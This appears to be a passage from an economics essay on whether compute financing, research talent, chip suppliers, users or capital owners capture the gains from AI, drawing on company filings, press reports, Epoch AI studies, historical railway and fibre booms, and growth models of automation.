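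Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic financed a $50 billion building programme, announced in November 2025 when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors still lent nearly $50 billion. About $15.2 billion went towards data centres at five sites, and the other $34.5 billion was for TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the TPU money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

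That is strong evidence that a laboratory doesn't need to own its plant or have the money to buy it, but weaker evidence that any talented group could do the same, because suppliers guaranteed most of the debt. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. The guarantee saves at most that much, because some of the gap exists because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Google gave similar support at the data-centre sites.

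Those who think capital decides who leads reply that companies that rent out compute choose whom to serve. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it and compete with it. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its orders. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in finance, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. Other leases are less secure, such as one with SpaceX that either side could end on 90 days' notice, according to the company filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

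But the lessors would lose a lot by refusing. Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud business has under contract, and lessors that own shares in Anthropic have little reason to ruin it. The reply applies most strongly to small laboratories, which are in a much worse position because they lack this leverage. Anthropic, the industry's most successful lessee, is reducing its dependence by taking on more of an owner's work. Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, it arranges its own supply of chips, while partners provide the land, power and buildings. It expects these sites to supply a growing share of its compute.

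## The view that talent and ideas decide who leads

People who think that money follows talent start from the fact that Anthropic leased computing capacity it could not buy. Nvidia and the cloud companies serve almost anyone who can pay, and SpaceX leases chips to Anthropic despite running a competing laboratory. Nobody sells good research judgement this way. Few people have shown that they can choose the right experiments to run on a very large computer, so investors compete to fund the teams that include them.

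Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), set out a version of this view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve models by making them bigger. Now that budgets are huge, he expects new ideas to matter more, and calls this a return to "the age of research again, just with big computers". He argued that ideas need little compute at first. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two GPUs, and they tested the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 64 at most. Sutskever accepted that building the very best system takes far more compute, which means that a laboratory with a breakthrough must still find the chips to exploit it.

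Sara Hooker, who ran the Canadian company Cohere's research laboratory before co-founding Adaption Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier because researchers have found better data and training methods. But the leading laboratories apply the same improvements to their large models, so a laboratory with a small budget may still fall behind.

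Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told the news site 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy protects a company only briefly and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He had hired mostly recent graduates, and he said that one of the laboratory's best-known inventions, a way for models to use less memory, began with a young researcher's personal interest. He also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the American ban on exporting advanced chips was. So although Liang believed firmly in talent, he named compute as his main constraint, and money alone could not remove it, at least in China.

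### Why bigger computers raise researchers' pay

Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in ability lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market. In AI, a better training method improves the work of every chip a laboratory uses. Anthropic's research compute cost about $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $13 billion. At that rate, an idea that achieved the same results with 1% less compute would save $130 million a year. If the research budget grew fourfold, as Anthropic's total compute spending does each year, the same 1% would save $520 million.

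Top pay in AI has risen enormously. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts staffing costs at the laboratory DeepMind at about $345,000 per employee in the mid-2010s. It puts top pay in the field at up to $500,000 in 2017, and at more than $700,000 for leading engineers around 2023. By 2025 Meta was reportedly offering up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year, according to The Decoder. That is 150 times the top figure for 2017. Top pay therefore grew about 1.9-fold a year, while training costs grew about 2.4-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the press reports exceptional contracts.

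Most of a $75 million salary is economic rent, since few researchers would leave the field if it paid them $5 million instead. California law helps them collect it by voiding most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But under Rosen's mechanism, researchers are valuable because compute budgets are large. That makes talent and physical capital complements, and gives no reason to think that talent could replace chips.

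### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta spent about $38 billion on capital projects in 2024, yet by the spring of 2025 it was struggling to keep up with DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips. Fortune (2025) lists several staff who had left Meta, including Boris Cherny, who moved to Anthropic and created its programming agent, Claude Code. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Meta had many more chips than Anthropic, but that had not kept Cherny there. He did, however, need Anthropic's models to build Claude Code.

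In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then spent billions more on recruiting, according to a Verge article reproduced by techyes. Four OpenAI researchers signed with Meta on a single day: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). A month later Zhao became the group's chief scientist (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

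At least eight people left within about two months, some of them for OpenAI, according to a count cited by Gizmodo. Only one active member of the TBD Lab, the small team at the centre of the campaign, had left by then. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for years and now had to report to Wang, left around the end of 2025 to start his own company.

The best-known recruit was Andrew Tulloch. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta called inaccurate. He joined in October 2025 and was leaving by September 2026, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

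Meta raised its capital spending at the same time. In mid-2025 it expected to spend $66–72 billion that year, and it expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, almost four times what it spent in 2024.

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, ten months after the campaign began. By September a later version ranked third, behind two Anthropic models, on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Meta trained the next models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. According to Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026), the larger of them, Muse Wonder Full, came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 in October and beat it on a test of long programming tasks, though the test conditions differed between models.

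Meta then fell back, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder a score of 44 on the new version. That is 18 points below OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Wonder Full would presumably score higher.

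Meta's spending therefore brought it near the frontier in little more than a year, but not into the lead. Because Meta increased its spending on people and physical capital together, its recovery can't show which mattered more. Its weakness before that increase is better evidence for the talent view, since it already had plenty of chips.

OpenAI lost Zhao and many colleagues to Meta and still had the second-ranked model in November 2026, which complicates the idea that a few stars decide who leads. Much of a laboratory's knowledge is in shared code and in the memory of failed experiments, and most of it stays when one researcher resigns. This fits Liang's emphasis on the team better than it fits the case for nine-figure offers to individuals.

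### Laboratories funded on reputation

Investors have also given large sums to well-known researchers who had no physical capital and no product. The amounts below come from company announcements and press reports.

| Laboratory | Where founders had worked | Amount raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | OpenAI | $1 billion | September 2024 |
| SSI | OpenAI | $2 billion more | April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion | July 2025 |
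| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million | September 2025 |
| humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google | $480 million | January 2026 |
| AMI Labs | Meta | $1.03 billion | March 2026 |

SSI had about ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It was valued at $12 billion by July and released its first product in October. LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta.

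These investments reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. None of the laboratories in the table had a model among the top five in October 2026, although some have other aims. Periodic Labs, for example, works on scientific discovery, and SSI has said it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence.

Their budgets are also small. SSI's $3 billion would have paid for about four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026, when that compute cost almost $10 billion. Sutskever argues that large companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in research compute is narrower than it looks. This argument is weak for Anthropic, because most of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research.

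Investors who back a team also risk losing its researchers, who can resign, whereas chips belong to whoever bought them. Thinking Machines Lab lost Tulloch, a co-founder, to Meta, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in mid-2025. Lenders can take back equipment when a borrower fails, which is one reason they will finance chips at lower interest rates than any team of researchers could get on its reputation.

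Anthropic is the most successful example. It raised $124 million in May 2021, soon after its founders left OpenAI. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. It had therefore reached the frontier using about $10 billion of investors' cash, less than Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. Revenue from customers covered much of its other spending, and other companies paid for the data centres and equipment.

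### Workers who become owners

Laboratories provide much of their staff's pay in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. This saves cash, and spreading the shares over several years gives staff a reason to stay. If the company does well, its employees become rich as owners.

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 showed how much these stakes were worth. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filing that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, the options were worth about $144 billion (1.8 billion × $80.09) and the other awards about $91 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives a similar total of $232 billion, an average of $44 million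 for each of 5,300 employees. Holdings vary widely between early and recent recruits. Employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

Anthropic's seven founders have 237–241 million shares each, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two of them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, led the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The discovery that compute predictably improves models has made each of them about $20 billion on paper, though neither owns a data centre. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledge is not legally binding.

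| Holder | Value at $83 a share | Part of the $1.5 trillion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | $139 billion | 9% |
| Employees' options and awards | $232 billion | 15% |
| Amazon and Google | $309 billion | 21% |

The $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares. It appears to include shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for employees' options, while lower valuations from the same week seem to leave them out. With these shares counted, founders and staff together hold more of Anthropic than do the two cloud companies that supply much of its compute.

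The founders also have most of the voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives them 50.1% of votes on most matters, while a separate trust chooses a majority of the board. Another class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", has no votes. That description fits Amazon and Google. Investors rarely accept such terms unless the founders have more bargaining power than they do.

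OpenAI's staff have done well too. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. In October, current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

This evidence supports the talent view of who gained from Anthropic's rise. Founders and employees received their shares for work, and the value of those shares comes from a laboratory that owns hardly any physical capital. Cheaper compute would make them richer. Owners of physical capital also gained. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon also sells compute to Anthropic.

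The evidence covers only a few thousand people, however, so it is a weak guide to the prospects of skilled workers elsewhere. Those few thousand are also coming to rely less on their work and more on the shares they own. Shares pay their holders whether or not they still work, so an Anthropic employee with $44 million of stock already depends more on the company's profits than on the market for researchers.

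### Choosing an employer for its chips

Supporters of the compute view reply that researchers go where the chips are. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised recruits in July 2025 "by far the greatest compute per researcher". He told The Information that candidates used to ask how large a team they would manage, but now wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". A researcher with too few chips may see someone else test a good idea first, so access to compute matters a lot to their career. If researchers accept lower pay in return for more compute, a company with large data centres can hire them for less.

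Meta, however, offered the compute and still had to pay record salaries. Researchers also need only to use the chips, so a laboratory that leases them can compete for researchers, as Anthropic has done. How a laboratory shares its compute may also matter. Liang said his researchers could use DeepSeek's machines without asking permission, which a much larger company might not allow. The reply applies most strongly to poor laboratories and universities, which can offer neither the pay nor the chips.

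### If AI does the research

The talent view depends on research judgement staying scarce, but the laboratories are trying to automate it. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI, and the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

Partial automation could raise the pay of researchers with good judgement. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on each project at little cost and people still had to do the rest, each researcher could take part in ten times as many projects, and a laboratory would lose far more by choosing the wrong ones. The laboratory might, however, want fewer of the people who mainly write code and run experiments.

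Full automation would reverse this. If $1 million of compute a year could do everything a researcher does, no laboratory would have reason to pay the researcher much more than $1 million, and that limit would fall as compute became cheaper. Money that now goes to researchers would go to whoever supplied the compute, or to the laboratory's shareholders. Researchers who already had shares would keep a claim on the laboratory's profits, but those who joined the profession later would have little to bargain with.

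## The view that suppliers and users gain more than data-centre owners

When a laboratory pays for compute, the company that owns the data centre may keep little of the money. Warren Buffett described a similar problem in his letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders for 1985, explaining why he had closed the company's textile mills. Each new loom had looked certain to pay for itself, but rival mills bought the same looms, prices fell, and the savings went to customers.

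People who expect suppliers and users to gain more than data-centre owners point to two mechanisms. The seller of a scarce part, such as a chip, can raise its price until building a data centre is barely worthwhile for the buyer. Companies that have built similar data centres can also undercut each other until customers pay little more than the cost of running the machines. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon expects value to go to suppliers at bottlenecks, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

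### How a supplier can take the owner's profit

The data centre in the earlier example costs $8.5 billion a year and, in a shortage, brings in $10 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion of economic rent. Each dollar added to the price of its servers and networking adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, so a supplier could take all of the rent by raising that price from the usual $26 billion by $6.25 billion, or 24% (6.25 × 0.24 = 1.5). The owner would still build, because the $10 billion would cover the higher yearly cost.

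A supplier can do this only if buyers have no good alternative. Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips are attempts to create one. Rasgon estimated that custom chips sold at a margin of around 50% would lower the total cost of a data centre by about 19%.

### One dollar through the supply chain

In Rasgon's 2025 breakdown, 39 cents of each dollar spent on building an AI data centre went to GPUs and 13 cents to networking. Nearly a third went to electrical and mechanical equipment, including about 6 cents for generators and turbines and 5 for transformers. He put Nvidia's gross profit (revenue minus production costs) at 29 cents, although his stated margin of about 70%, applied to the 39 cents spent on GPUs, would give about 27.

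The higher figure fits Nvidia's current accounts. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which gives 29 cents of the dollar (39 × 0.748). Its operating profit, after research, sales and administration costs, was $77.5 billion, or 67% of its $115.8 billion revenue.

The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, gives the chip manufacturer TSMC's operating margin for the third quarter as 58.7%. SK hynix (2026), one of the three main memory makers, reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. Applying these margins to Rasgon's split gives a rough division of the profit:

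| Supplier | Revenue from each dollar | Latest operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, on GPUs | 39 cents | 67% | 26 cents |
| Chip foundries | 3–4 cents | 59% (TSMC) | about 2 cents |
| Memory makers | 3–4 cents | 80% (SK hynix) | about 3 cents |

The revenues overlap, because the foundries and memory makers are paid largely out of what customers spend on the chips, but the profits can be added. They total about 31 cents of each dollar, excluding any profit on networking or power equipment. This estimate uses company-wide margins, and TSMC's includes chips for phones.

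The table probably understates the memory makers' gain, because Rasgon's split predates most of the rise in memory prices. MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026) reports that the company's average price for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose by more than 25% in a single quarter. SK hynix's revenue was more than four times its level a year earlier, and the growth rates in Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) imply that its operating margin a year earlier was 47%.

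### Profit with and without factories

Most of the 31 cents goes to Nvidia, which designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Its profit comes mainly from its designs, software and market position, so it is a poor example of income flowing to owners of physical capital. TSMC is a much better one. Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026) puts the company's planned investment at up to $64 billion, about a third of its annualised revenue of $187 billion. Memory makers also own expensive factories. Some owners of physical capital in the AI industry therefore earn exceptional profits, but they own chip factories and sell to the owners of data centres.

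Employees can share in such profits. Under a 2025 wage agreement, SK hynix sets aside 10% of its operating profit for staff bonuses, which would come to about $6.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

Nvidia's suppliers can in turn reduce its profits. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion. That drop is worth roughly $4 billion in gross profit. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that starts in early 2027, so data-centre builders may end up paying some of those costs.

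Nvidia owns no factories, but it also carries risk. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and the new total equals about five quarters of operating profit at the latest rate. If data-centre construction slowed sharply, Nvidia might have to pay for components it could not sell.

Memory makers have lost heavily before. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, after the industry produced too much. It expects the current shortage to last until 2030, and its long-term agreements with 14 cloud companies cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Investors are less confident, since its shares trade at only 3.1 times the profit analysts expect for 2027. The agreements may also require data-centre owners to keep paying high prices for memory even if the price of compute falls.

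### Competition after the money is spent

Running the plant accounts for less than $1 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost, and the owner has to pay the rest whether or not anyone uses it. If there were too many data centres, an owner would be better off renting out chips at any price above the running cost than leaving them idle. The price of compute could then fall by almost 90% before the owner had reason to switch them off.

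For prices to fall that far, there must be spare capacity and customers must be able to move easily between suppliers. Neither long contracts nor the current shortage allows much of this. In a glut, Anthropic would have bought its short-term compute at a discount, not at a premium. The first mechanism, supplier pricing, is therefore visible in today's accounts, while the second is a prediction about what will happen when supply catches up. (Whether owners are recovering their investment in the meantime is a separate matter, taken up later.)

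### What users pay for the same result

Users already benefit greatly. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls to about one-thirteenth of its original level in a year.

The study uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. At those prices,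 a million answers would cost $300,000 with o3 and $400 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

That example is far from typical, because a thirteenfold yearly fall would cut the cost only 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, gives the rate at that stage as 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. If chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, other changes must account for the remaining factor of nearly nine (13 divided by 1.49). Smaller models, better training, more efficient software and lower profit margins could contribute. So users can pay much less per answer even while Nvidia and SK hynix charge more for their products.

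TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the study does not measure average prices. Many customers switch to better models when they appear, and their bills may rise. 爱范儿 also reports Epoch's warnings that developers may have trained some models to do well on the benchmarks, and that three years of data is too little to describe every trend precisely. Estimates vary widely with the method and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

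Competition limits how long a laboratory can charge a high price for the same capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. But the economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading laboratories' own models are quickly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of capability. Either way, a customer satisfied with last year's capability pays much less for it.

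### Railways and optical fibre

Supporters of this view often compare data centres with railways. During the Railway Mania of the 1840s, Britain's network grew from about 2,000 miles to more than 6,000. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that railway investment peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income. According to Epoch AI, the AI build-out took 1.4% of American gross domestic product in early 2026.

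Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, according to the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner. Many investors had paid only a deposit on their shares, and the companies kept demanding the rest as prices fell. The public did much better. In *Railways and Economic Growth in England and Wales* (1970), Gary Hawke estimated that replacing the railways' services with other transport in 1865 would have cost between 7% and 11% of national income.

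Optical fibre followed a similar course. Between 1996 and 2001, American telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fibre, switches and wireless networks. When the boom ended, their shares lost about $2 trillion in value. By one widely quoted estimate, companies were using less than 5% of the fibre they had laid. New equipment had also multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground by sending many colours of light down a single strand.

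Tyco spent about $3 billion on an undersea network and agreed in 2004 to sell it to the Indian company VSNL for $130 million. VSNL could charge low prices and still make money because it did not have to recover what Tyco had spent. Cheap capacity like this helped online video and cloud computing spread over the following decade.

A failed AI data centre would leave much less behind than Tyco's cables, which could carry traffic for decades. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre goes on equipment that lasts five or six years. Someone who bought the site after that equipment wore out would get a building, cooling equipment and a valuable grid connection, but would need new chips to run frontier models. The public would therefore have to benefit mainly while the chips still worked, or from models and methods that outlast them.

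The short life of chips also gives owners some protection, because a glut of chips shrinks as old ones wear out or become obsolete, whereas a glut of fibre can last for many years. Large AI data centres run at 60–80% of capacity on average, which is far from the glut of fibre in 2001. Efficiency gains are the closest parallel with fibre. If models need far less compute for each task, every chip can serve more customers, just as each strand of fibre came to carry more traffic. Prices would collapse if demand then grew more slowly than this effective capacity, but that hasn't happened so far.

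### How much of the value innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. He used data for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to examine how much productivity growth led to extra profit and how much to lower prices.

This low figure combines two estimates. Innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first, and their share then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up. If the benefit to society lasts indefinitely and r is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, the innovators' part of the total is

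0.07 × r / (r + 0.20).

At a rate of 9%, this gives 2.2%.

Nordhaus measured profit beyond the ordinary return on capital, so his result is compatible with data-centre owners earning a normal return. His estimate is also an average across the economy, and Nvidia is clearly keeping far more than an average innovator. The estimate is most useful as a reason to doubt that any large profit in AI will last.

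### Whether a few large owners can keep prices high

The main reply is that the data-centre industry is concentrated. Three companies dominate the world cloud market, and a few large firms can avoid ruinous price competition by building less. David Kreps and José Scheinkman modelled this in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983), where two firms first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price. Both limit their capacity because they know overbuilding would drive prices down, so the price stays above cost.

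For several firms of equal size that hold back in this way, the standard formula for the profit margin is

(price − cost) / price = 1 / (number of firms × sensitivity of demand).

Cost here includes the cost of capacity, and sensitivity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If sensitivity is 1.5, three firms earn a margin of 22% above all their costs, and ten firms earn about 7%.

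The hyperscalers do not seem to be holding back investment, since their capital expenditure rose by 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Other builders are growing even faster. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's data-centre sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. The same figures imply that these customers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from about 31% to 44%. This somewhat overstates how widely ownership has spread, because the hyperscalers also use chips of their own design and lease capacity from some of the smaller clouds. Still, with this many new entrants, data-centre owners will find it hard to restrain supply once chips are plentiful.

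American railways had the same difficulty in the late nineteenth century. The few companies serving each major route repeatedly agreed to keep rates up, but the agreements broke down because each company could gain by cutting its rates to fill its trains. Congress banned the most common kind of agreement in 1887. By 1894 about a quarter of the country's track belonged to insolvent companies. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan then merged many of the lines, and profits became steadier. Concentration eventually helped the owners, but many of the original investors had already lost their money.

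## The view that full automation would shift income to owners of capital

If machines did all work, including making more machines, owners of capital as a group could receive nearly all income, even if competition held every data-centre owner to an ordinary return. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower the labour share.

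The economists who hold this view use "capital" to mean everything productive other than labour, including software, patents and trained models as well as buildings and equipment. Shareholders in an AI laboratory that leases its chips therefore count as owners of capital too.

### How substitution divides income

A standard description of an economy's output is

Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The number p sets the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − p). If p is −1 the elasticity is 0.5, and if p is 0.5 the elasticity is 2. As p approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

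When firms compete, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. That is aY^(1−p)K^(p−1) for a unit of capital and (1 − a)Y^(1−p)L^(p−1) for a unit of labour. Multiplying each by its quantity and dividing gives

capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^p.

If capital earns a third of income, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5. If capital per worker then grows tenfold, the ratio changes by a factor of 10^p. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 0.05, and capital's share is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to 1.58, and capital's share is 1.58/2.58, or about 61%. The same formulas give output and wages, shown here as multiples of their starting levels.

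| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

In the top row, owners have ten times as much capital but earn 80% less from it in total. In the third row, workers' share of income falls from 67% to 39%, but their pay rises by 72% because output triples. Extra capital raises wages unless machines are perfect substitutes for people. A falling labour share and falling wages are therefore different predictions, which people arguing about full automation often confuse.

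### When automation lowers wages

The table changes the amount of capital and leaves the technology alone. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, examined a change in technology. They set the elasticity at 1 and treated automation as a rise in a, meaning that machines take over some of the work people did. This makes the economy richer, which tends to raise wages, but it also reduces labour's share of the total. The wage rises only if

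(1 − a) × ln(K/L) > 1.

Capital and labour are measured in units that make the new technology worth adopting once the ratio of capital to labour (K/L) passes 1. If a is a third, automation is profitable for firms but lowers wages when K/L is between 1 and about 4.5.

Full automation raises the return to capital in the short run, but higher returns lead people to invest more, until the return falls back to what savers require. If labour is the only input that people can't accumulate, workers then receive the remaining gain. But land and minerals are also limited, and their owners may take the gain instead. In Korinek and Stiglitz's extreme case, where machines replace workers perfectly, all the long-run gains from productivity growth go to owners of natural resources, and owners of machines earn only the return savers require.

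Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about poor countries. A country that exports textiles and imports food could lose much of its export income if machines elsewhere made textiles more cheaply. A government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but there is no world government to do the same between countries.

### Piketty and the past

The most widely discussed version of the argument is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It starts from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In Piketty's account, only shocks such as wars, or heirs who squander their money, interrupt the process.

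Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than hands to hold them, hammers become less useful and hands become more valuable. Saving by the rich therefore lowered the return on capital and raised wages. They place the historical economy in the top row of the table.

They cite several kinds of evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this, at least for the United States. Among countries using the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also worked mainly on saving labour. If machines could fully replace workers, inventors would have concentrated on improving the machines, because in an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as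 making the workers 1% more efficient. And if machines had never needed people, each technical advance would have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries.

Piketty's main evidence against capital and labour being complements came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both countries had unusually little capital relative to output, and capital's share of income was also low. If capital and labour were complements, scarcity should have raised capital's share. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and accounting for depreciation and changes in the prices of capital goods.

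Capital per worker has grown enormously, but capital's share of income has not fallen to the 5% shown in the top row of the table. The usual explanation is that inventions also made each worker more productive, so capital did not outgrow labour after adjusting for productivity. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls the elasticity "empirically contested" and adds that it may not be stable. These doubts matter less for a forecast about full automation, because the forecast depends on the elasticity changing.

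### From full automation to growing inequality

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production would not require their labour. A shortage of workers would then no longer limit what additional robots could produce, so the robot owners' income could keep growing and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

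Under full automation, income would become at least as concentrated as wealth, which is far more concentrated than income is today. The Gini coefficient measures concentration from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the figure for income to rise well above 0.75 under full automation, because poorer families' wealth is often a house, which does not help make robots or computers. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

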